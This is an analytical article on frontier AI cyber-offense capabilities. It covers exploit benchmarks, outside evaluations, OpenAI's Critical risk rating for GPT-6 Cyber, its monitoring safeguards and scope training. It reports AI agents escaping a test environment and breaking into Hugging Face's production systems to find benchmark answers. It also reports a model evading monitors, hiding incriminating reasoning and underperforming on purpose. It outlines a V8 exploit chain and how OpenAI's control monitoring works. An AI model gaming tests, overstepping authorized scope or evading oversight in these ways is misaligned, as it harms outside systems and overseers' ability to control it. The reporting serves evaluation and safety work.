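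### What one high-severity flaw gives an attacker

An attacker who exploits the faulty JIT compiler controls the process that runs the malicious page. This is serious, but the process is still sandboxed. To reach the user's files, the attacker normally needs another flaw in the parent process or the operating system.

Firefox 159 fixed several candidates for that second step. One of them, CVE-2026-117861, let an attacker escape the sandbox through the component that handles navigation between pages. Mozilla rated it high as well, presumably because an attacker can't use it without first taking over a sandboxed process. Together, the two flaws could let a web page install software, which meets Mozilla's definition of critical. Flaws are therefore much more useful to an attacker when they can be combined, and the total of 81 doesn't show whether they can be.

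Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Hundreds of attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits, which worked only with the sandbox turned off, according to Particle.news' *Claude Opus 4.6 Uncovers 22 Firefox Flaws, Including 14 High-Severity*.

JavaScript objects inherit behavior from shared templates called prototypes, and an attacker who alters a prototype in the parent process can change how that process treats every object based on it. Human researchers had escaped the sandbox this way several times, and after their reports Mozilla froze the prototypes by default so that nobody could alter them. This kind of defense can block a whole group of undiscovered flaws, which repairing each reported case separately would not do. Mozilla's engineers later found in their harness logs that Mythos had tried this route many times and that the frozen prototypes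 had stopped it.

These layers do not always stop an attack. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, on fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and compromised six recent Firefox releases. With about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer and steal saved passwords. The victim only had to load a page. Attackers could use the fixes for OpenAI's 81 flaws in the same way between publication and delivery, which is a good reason for Mozilla to release updates every two weeks.

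## Benchmark scores and outside evaluations

A benchmark can test every model on the same tasks under the same limits, unlike the Firefox and Linux campaigns. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5 percent of ExploitGym, compared with 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access and 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But the outside lab Irregular found almost no difference between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra on a different set of tasks.

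### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym tests only whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The University of California, Berkeley led the project, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). Researchers from three other academic institutions and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took part. The academics designed the benchmark, while the companies commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. OpenAI and two of its main competitors therefore had some influence on a test that OpenAI now uses to advertise its models.

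The benchmark has 898 tasks, each taken from a real vulnerability (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It starts roughly where OpenAI's Linux pipeline was after validation.

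The target machine holds a flag, a secret value that the model can read only by running code with rights it shouldn't have. The machine generates a new flag each time, so the model can't have memorized it. After the model submits the right flag, an AI judge reads the record of the attempt to check whether the model used the assigned vulnerability. The researchers compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

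The judge makes a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 cases it had got in through some other flaw. Usually it had noticed a more useful mistake close to the assigned one. More rarely, a model decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. ExploitGym counts these as failures because it is meant to measure how dangerous a particular flaw is, though a real attacker would be just as happy with the other route. (OpenAI has also put honeypots next to hard ExploitGym problems, to see whether a model attacks something outside its assignment.)

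In one successful attempt, GPT-5.4 started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only a harmless error in the normal version. The model worked out that V8's compiler did not check the type of object it received, and wrote a variant that made V8 treat an ordinary object as text. V8 then read past the end of the object into neighboring memory. The model used the contents of that memory to learn where V8 kept its data, and built a fake text object that let it read memory at any address. Finally, it redirected one of V8's function calls to the program that prints the flag.

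That attack worked because the benchmark normally turns off several standard defenses, including the random placement of programs in memory and V8's internal sandbox. With these defenses back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its own code. When Wang and colleagues repeated every successful attempt with the defenses on, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. An ExploitGym score therefore measures exploit-writing skill under favorable conditions, and a model that solves half the tasks can't necessarily break into half of those programs in normal use.

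The test is strict in other ways. Each model had one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks at the end, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Some tasks may also be impossible, because not every flaw has a known exploit. All the models together, including the six-hour runs, solved 239 tasks. The highest achievable score could be well below 100 percent, which would make 48.5 percent a stronger result than it appears.

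### Which ExploitGym scores can be compared

OpenAI reported an ExploitGym score of 39.5 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and later reported 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the company changed how it runs the test. In August, it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. According to a footnote in its August announcement, OpenAI had moved all its ExploitGym runs to a "new internal implementation" in isolated environments, with strict monitoring for misaligned behavior. Tighter isolation may have lowered scores by closing off shortcuts, such as looking up a published exploit.

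The June scores don't match the original researchers' results either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks, or 13.4 percent. OpenAI's June figure for the model was 25.95 percent, which works out to 233 tasks. OpenAI may have counted every captured flag, since 233 is much closer to the 210 flags GPT-5.5 captured in the original study than to its 120 official successes. OpenAI could also have given the model more time.

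| Who ran the test, and when | Scores |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview 17.5%, GPT-5.5 13.4%, GPT-5.4 6.0% |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%, GPT-5.5 25.95% |
| OpenAI, figures given at the GPT-6 Cyber launch | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra (Daybreak Blue) 42.4%, GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1% |

Only scores in the same row can be compared. The same model, GPT-5.5, scored nearly twice as high in the second row as in the first, so the scores don't show that GPT-6 Cyber is almost three times as good as Mythos Preview.

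The launch scores are probably comparable with each other. Astra's 42.4 percent matches the figure from the September release in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so OpenAI seems to have kept the same setup, or at least reused the number. However, no whole number of tasks out of 898 rounds to 48.5 percent (435 gives 48.4 and 436 gives 48.6), which suggests that OpenAI either averaged several attempts or no longer used exactly 898 tasks.

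If the setup was the same, GPT-6 Cyber's 6.1-point lead over Astra is unlikely to be due to chance on a test of this size. The lead is smaller than the 10.3-point gap between GPT-5.6-Cyber and Astra, so most of the gain came with the general model.

Refusals might account for part of the 6.1 points. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra itself may refuse a task, which counts as a failure. In the original study, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, or 4 percent, with the filters off. If Astra refused equally often and would have solved a little under half of those tasks, refusals would have lowered its score by slightly less than two points. The filters have a much larger effect. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 solved no tasks, and in 88 percent of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action.

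Models may also have read about the flaws during training. According to noze, in OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, the harder V8 benchmark, Astra scored 100 percent on the original version but 39.0 percent on one that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Prior exposure may explain much of that drop, though the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. ExploitGym is also a fixed collection of older flaws. Many of its tasks have no published exploit, which helps, but many have public write-ups and patches. I expect prior exposure to inflate the scores of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber by similar amounts, since one is built on the other, so it should affect their absolute scores more than the gap between them.

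ExploitGym also leaves out web applications, where a flaw is often a missing permission check, like the one in Larkspur, rather than a memory error. OpenAI used a separate test for web applications.

### What Irregular tested

Irregular's main benchmark, FrontierCyber, starts earlier in the process. The model gets a real, current product and a goal that Irregular can check, such as running code on a database server. Irregular doesn't plant a vulnerability or prepare a route to the goal. Depending on the task, the model has to find a new flaw or work out how to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

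Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that a list of discovered vulnerabilities is weaker evidence than a completed attack, because the faulty code may not run in the product as installed, or an attacker's input may never reach it. It also points out that nobody can repeat a discovery campaign as a fair test of the next model, because the results depend on timing, tools and luck, and disclosed flaws are no longer secret. Both points apply to OpenAI's Firefox campaign. The first does not apply to the Linux campaign, at least on OpenAI's test machines, because the agents had to gain root.

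In September, Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 FrontierCyber challenges and on two other test sets, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges. In CyScenarioBench, the model has to carry out long attacks, planning several stages and recovering from its mistakes. The Atomic Challenges are shorter tasks that each test one skill.

| Irregular's September tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
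|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and only the Elite label matched the results. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

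Evasion was the one skill on which Astra barely improved. The network attack and exploitation tasks are now too easy to measure further progress.

Astra's successes included new zero-days. In a widely used open-source database, it found a memory flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. On an up-to-date phone, it found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular reported the flaws to the companies and projects concerned. Astra's successful runs cost much less than Sol's if the price per token (a small chunk of text) is the same for both models.

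Irregular tested GPT-6 Cyber on a larger set of 288 challenges. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra solved 96. Chance could easily explain a difference of six, so these totals don't show that Astra is better, but they don't support the claim that GPT-6 Cyber is better overall either. GPT-6 Cyber had an advantage on long, multi-step tasks but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges.

GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of the 288 challenges, and Astra solved 96. The 86 that Astra solved in September is not directly comparable, because the set then had only 226 challenges. Astra's success rate fell from 38 percent on the smaller set to 33 percent on the larger one. If Irregular kept all the old challenges and Astra repeated its earlier results on them, Astra solved only 10 of the 62 new ones. The new challenges were probably harder, as one would expect if Irregular wants the benchmark to remain useful as models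 improve.

### The failure against fully hardened targets

Press reports of the GPT-6 Cyber launch disagree about whether the model failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests or in OpenAI's. Irregular's tests are more likely. Its September assessment of Astra said that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and the failure on the 15 hardest challenges also supports this. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had reported a similar failure by GPT-5.6 in its July system card, and both companies could have found the same limit in GPT-6 Cyber.

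OpenAI's September claim that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems doesn't necessarily contradict Irregular's finding, because a system can be well protected without having every defense in place. One of Irregular's cases falls between the two descriptions. Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, so the exploit wouldn't by itself take over an ordinary installation.

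### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published stronger evidence on defended networks. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

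Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every run that finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

GPT-6 Cyber isn't one of the two models, but it is a version of Astra with extra security training, so it would be surprising if it did much worse. The result also shows that Astra can get through a better-defended network even when no one has left a path for it. I think this seriously challenges an interpretation of Irregular's September finding that says Astra is dangerous only to badly protected organizations. It doesn't contradict the finding itself, because a more secure simulated network may still be much less secure than a fully hardened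 one.

Zero Energy can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than Astra, because both solved it every time. Ranges are quickly becoming too easy for new models. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

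### Comparisons with rival models

These tests do not include the latest models from OpenAI's competitors. AISI's Zero Energy results do not cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 models, though AISI plans to test other companies' models. The launch scores on ExploitGym cover only OpenAI's models.

The spring models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closely matched when tested on the same tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym overall, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12. Wang and colleagues consider kernel tasks an especially important sign of advanced ability because timing and memory layout are so hard to predict in the kernel. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert-level security puzzles and Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, gentic.news reported.

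A later version of Mythos Preview moved ahead of GPT-5.5 on AISI's ranges. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. The later version's results do show how much a company can change a model's performance between versions with the same name, so the spring's rankings are a poor guide to how Mythos 5.2 compares with GPT-6 Cyber.

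Irregular could fill this gap, since it already runs other developers' models on the same three sets of tests. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for example, reports that the open-weight model did best on the short Atomic tasks.

### Why OpenAI and Irregular got different results

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks is compatible with Irregular's results, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. ExploitGym gives the model a flaw to exploit, while FrontierCyber often requires it to find one first. Being better at writing exploits doesn't help on tasks where the model fails to find a flaw.

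If both models found a usable flaw in 40 percent of cases and then exploited it at their ExploitGym rates, GPT-6 Cyber would complete 19.4 percent of the tasks (0.40 × 48.5) and Astra 17.0 percent (0.40 × 42.4). The gap would shrink from 6.1 points to 2.4, or about seven challenges out of 288, and chance alone could easily hide or reverse a difference that small. The real proportions are surely different, but Irregular's totals are compatible with a modest, real advantage for GPT-6 Cyber at writing exploits.

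The number of attempts can also affect a score. Irregular sometimes reports the average success rate and sometimes whether a model solved a task at least once. On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59 percent but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Counting a task as solved after any success makes models look more alike. A model that succeeds on 40 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving a task at least once in five independent attempts, and one that succeeds on 60 percent has a 99 percent chance, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 7 points.

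A lab's harness can also favor one model. In the original ExploitGym study, each model used a coding tool recommended for it, but all received nearly the same instructions, which Wang and colleagues warn may suit some models better than others. A specialized model might do best in the kind of harness its developer used for training and lose some of that advantage in an outside lab's harness.

Scores also depend on how many tokens a model may use per attempt. AISI found that each doubling of this limit raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a model solves 30 percent of tasks with 10 million tokens and each doubling adds five points, it will solve 35 percent with 20 million and 40 percent with 40 million. A model that uses more tokens to get its results will therefore score better under a high limit than under a low one. OpenAI noted in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber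 tended to use more tokens than Sol. If the same is true of GPT-6 Cyber, that would also fit its stronger results on long tasks.

The evaluators' limits were low compared with what OpenAI spent on Linux. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular limited runs to 1,000 steps, which usually cost no more than $20, though a few of the hardest approached $100. OpenAI's Linux run cost roughly $1,280 per exploit. A well-funded attacker could also spend far more than $100 on a valuable target, so a model's failure on a hard challenge under these limits is weak evidence of what it could do with a larger budget.

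## Why OpenAI rated the model "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "Critical." OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model meets that definition, and no benchmark score is enough by itself. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already rated Critical on September 1, two days before releasing it.

### What High and Critical mean

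OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and the second, which it applied to Astra, in April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The three areas in which OpenAI tracks this risk are cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of AI to improve itself.

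| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | The model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm |
| Cyber definition | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | It finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and writes working exploits without human intervention, or it devises and carries out complete, novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
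| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | The same test, applied to a greater danger |

A model needs to meet only one of the two Critical conditions. The first is about exploits, and the second is about whole attacks. In the Larkspur example, a model that finds the preview flaw and writes an exploit for it has done what the first condition describes, but for only one program. To meet the second condition, a model told only to get the letters at a certain hospital would have to choose its own way in, perhaps through a new flaw in Larkspur, and complete the attack against strong defenses.

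The framework does not define "many", "hardened" or "critical systems", or explain how a hardened target differs from a reasonably hardened one. It does give examples of "novel" operations, such as those that use new zero-days or new methods of command and control, which is how an intruder controls the machines it has taken over. An attack that follows a familiar plan could therefore count as novel if it depends on a previously unknown flaw.

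### Who makes the decision

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can accept them or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside lab. It judges all the evidence together, so a high score doesn't automatically lead to a rating. It then reviews the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model.

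The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. No outside body has to agree, and OpenAI commits to outside evaluations only when it thinks a model warrants them and they are feasible.

The testing rules lean toward caution. OpenAI is supposed to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best tools available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what attackers might do with the model.

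Rating GPT-6 Cyber Critical can't have been a difficult decision, because OpenAI had made the model by giving more security training to one it already considered Critical. A lower rating would have required evidence that the training had made the model much weaker.

### From High in July to Critical in September

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explained High partly as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits, so that ability alone could not distinguish Critical from High.

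OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On July 9, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, at the same level. OpenAI's tests suggested that the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed within days. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on recent internal tests and expert opinion, that it could not rule out Critical capability. In response, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

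OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "Critical" rating and gave the evidence for it. Experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to root.

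OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent flaws, and on that version Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an exploit chain. This was better evidence that Astra could discover flaws independently than its perfect score on the original version, since no training data could have contained these two.

On November 5, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Cyber as Critical under the same framework, as Bot Mutiny reported.

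### The instruction to halt development

Beyond its general demand for safeguards, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate for a Critical model. At the time, OpenAI had specified these only for High, and it said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

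OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but that wording still stood when Astra crossed the threshold. OpenAI's September 1 announcement linked to the April 2025 version. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that the company would "evolve" the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that a new version was in preparation. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to require this.

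OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, after introducing new security requirements. But it continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. It attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. In its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI did not mention the instruction to halt or explain how it had complied.

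The instruction applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards. If the requirements it published for Astra count as those standards, OpenAI could resume development without breaking the rule. Under these requirements, OpenAI must prevent malicious users from getting exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or help with complete attacks on hardened targets. It must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without authorization. OpenAI then judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

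A stricter reader would object that these standards are mostly goals, since they don't establish how often a safeguard may fail or who should check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, similarly argued that nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough to meet the standards for High. This vagueness matters more at Critical, where the standard determines when a halt may end. OpenAI interrupted the riskiest work and improved its security before continuing, which fits the purpose of the instruction fairly well. However, some development continued while the standards were still being worked out, which fits the text less well.

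### The safeguards that came with the rating

The framework distinguishes misuse, in which a malicious customer uses the model for an attack, from misalignment, in which the model attacks something by itself while pursuing a harmless goal. Misalignment is a danger as soon as a model in training can run code, which is why a Critical rating has consequences long before release.

For development, OpenAI required stronger isolation of any work that runs model-written code, so that a break-in at one point should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also encrypted the stored copies of Astra and barred teams from using a new version internally until it had passed tests of its behavior.

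OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

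An hour is a long time for agents that may have averaged an exploit every two minutes in the Linux run. OpenAI has since described faster controls. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem, so the automatic stop is probably the more important improvement.

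Astra can sometimes evade the monitoring. OpenAI found that it could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This hardly undermines Astra's own rating, since there is no level above Critical, but a future model that hid its abilities could be rated too low and given weaker safeguards.

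OpenAI tried to prevent misuse partly by training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relied on filters outside the model to stop the attempts that Astra didn't refuse.

GPT-6 Cyber can't use refusals the way Astra does, because its customers need it to write exploits. The framework lets OpenAI argue that a model refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access, and it doesn't require all three arguments. Restrictions on who may use GPT-6 Cyber therefore have to provide much of the protection that refusals provide for Astra.

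### How the results fit the definition

The Linux run supports much of the first Critical condition, because the agents both found and exploited flaws in a hardened system. People built the harness beforehand and reviewed the findings afterwards, but neither activity amounts to steering an attack, and the framework explicitly allows a model to use tools. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 exploited flaws were previously unknown. That is somewhat fewer than the figure of about 630 implied by the report that a third were already public, but either number is large enough to show that the model can routinely write zero-day exploits.

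But the definition requires many hardened systems, and the kernel is only one, however many flaws it contains. Local flaws like these are also usually rated high rather than critical, so they don't cover "all severity levels". The Firefox campaign adds a second hardened system, but it supports only the part of the condition about finding flaws. OpenAI's 81 reports showed that the flaws were real, though the reports didn't necessarily include exploits.

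In July, Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws in the same harness, but OpenAI rated it High. If a large number of kernel exploits were enough for Critical, Sol would have had a good claim to that rating too. Sol's work matches one of the framework's examples of High, the automated discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

GPT-5.6-Cyber also stayed at High, even though it found more than the flaws in V8 and an operating system kernel. *Cybersecurity & Protection* reports that it also found at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system and three critical ones in a widely used database. OpenAI seems to reserve Critical for models that can complete an attack through several layers of defense, not just find or exploit individual flaws.

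Astra's browser attack is therefore better evidence for the rating than either of the campaigns that made headlines in November. It began with a file and ended with commands running outside the sandbox. Other tests widen the range of systems to include a database. The exploit Irregular reported there worked over a network, and flaws that allow this kind of access can be scored as critical. Together with the phone, the browser and the operating systems, the database makes a reasonable case for "many". GPT-6 Cyber is built on the model that produced most of this evidence.

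It is unclear whether the model met the definition's requirement to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's plain-language version from September requires only that no person guide each step. If an expert chose a promising part of the browser, let the model work for a day, and then told it to abandon a dead end, the model would meet the September wording but not the original. Experts led the browser and operating system tests, so the difference could matter. Settling the question would require a record of what they told the model.

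The model can meet the first condition despite its failures against fully hardened targets, because the definition doesn't require success against every hardened system or against the hardest ones. A model that attacks 100 hardened systems and gets into 30 has succeeded against many of them, even though it has failed against most, probably including the best protected.

A good counterargument starts from the framework's reason for the Critical threshold, which is that exploits for "all software" could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. If the model can't break into those systems, its success against others doesn't show that it poses this danger. But this assumes that military and industrial systems are as well protected as Irregular's hardest targets. Many factories and utilities run old software that they rarely update, and many depend on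 the same operating systems and databases as everyone else.

Irregular's finding is stronger evidence against the second condition, which concerns complete attacks on hardened targets. In September, the public evidence for that condition was limited. A later UK government test strengthens the case, because Astra got through a defended network with no planted way in. However, the network was simulated, and the result came out three months after the rating.

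The break-in at Hugging Face raises the opposite possibility, that OpenAI set the bar for Critical too high or applied it too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The attack would still fit the definition of High if Hugging Face was only "reasonably hardened".

The evidence as a whole makes the rating defensible on the first condition. But the most important evidence, the complete attack on a hardened browser, comes from OpenAI's own assessment. Irregular's nearest equivalent worked with the browser's content sandbox turned off.

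### A precaution that OpenAI controls

OpenAI's behavior in August supports the view that the rating is a precaution. The company acted when it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused work it wanted to do, accepted higher computing costs, and expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work at launch. If OpenAI had seen the rating only as advertising, it would have had little reason to begin with an uncertain assessment and a delay.

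It makes sense to give the higher rating in a doubtful case. If the assessment was too cautious, defenders lost some time and had a less helpful model, but wrongly keeping Astra at High might have led OpenAI to train and test a dangerous model in an environment that a weaker one had already escaped.

The release decision is harder to describe as a precaution. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose most of the tests, and judged its own safeguards. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. The rating affected how OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, but the framework left the company free to decide that a few weeks of additional work had made release acceptable. The framework also permits OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep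 its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Outside tests limit this discretion only a little. Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute measured what the models could do, but neither approves OpenAI's ratings or its safeguards. OpenAI also tested Astra with the US government. The company's president, Greg Brockman, declined to give details when asked how that worked, according to Fortune (2026).

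The ratings are also hard to compare between companies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, based its cyber threshold on whether a model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. That depends partly on what attackers can already do without the model, whereas OpenAI's Critical definition depends on what the model can do, so the same model could meet one and not the other. A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is closer to Google's approach and describes the cyber risk in terms of making large attacks easier to carry out or more damaging. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation.

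OpenAI has proposed common rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going past agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit would lie or how a company would pass the check. Under the current framework, OpenAI decides both.

Independent auditors may soon examine some of this. On December 3, the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish when the company halted training, what it allowed to continue, and how much the experts helped Astra attack the browser. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are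 due on January 31, 2027.

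## Training the model to stay within authorized targets

A model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber can do damage even on a legitimate job if it attacks the wrong system. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within *scope*, the set of systems and actions that a security team has authorized. In a test designed to draw the model out of scope, it made an unauthorized attack in 0.07 percent of runs.

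### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The assigned task was the ExploitGym benchmark, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and searched for the answers. They worked their way to a Hugging Face production database that contained the benchmark's solutions.

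The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, according to a technical report OpenAI later published. They also successfully attacked one other outside service and made other attempts that failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had root access on at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

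OpenAI was also a victim. Its agents read 956 secrets stored on its internal systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

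The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because its database offered a way to get a good result on a test. Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

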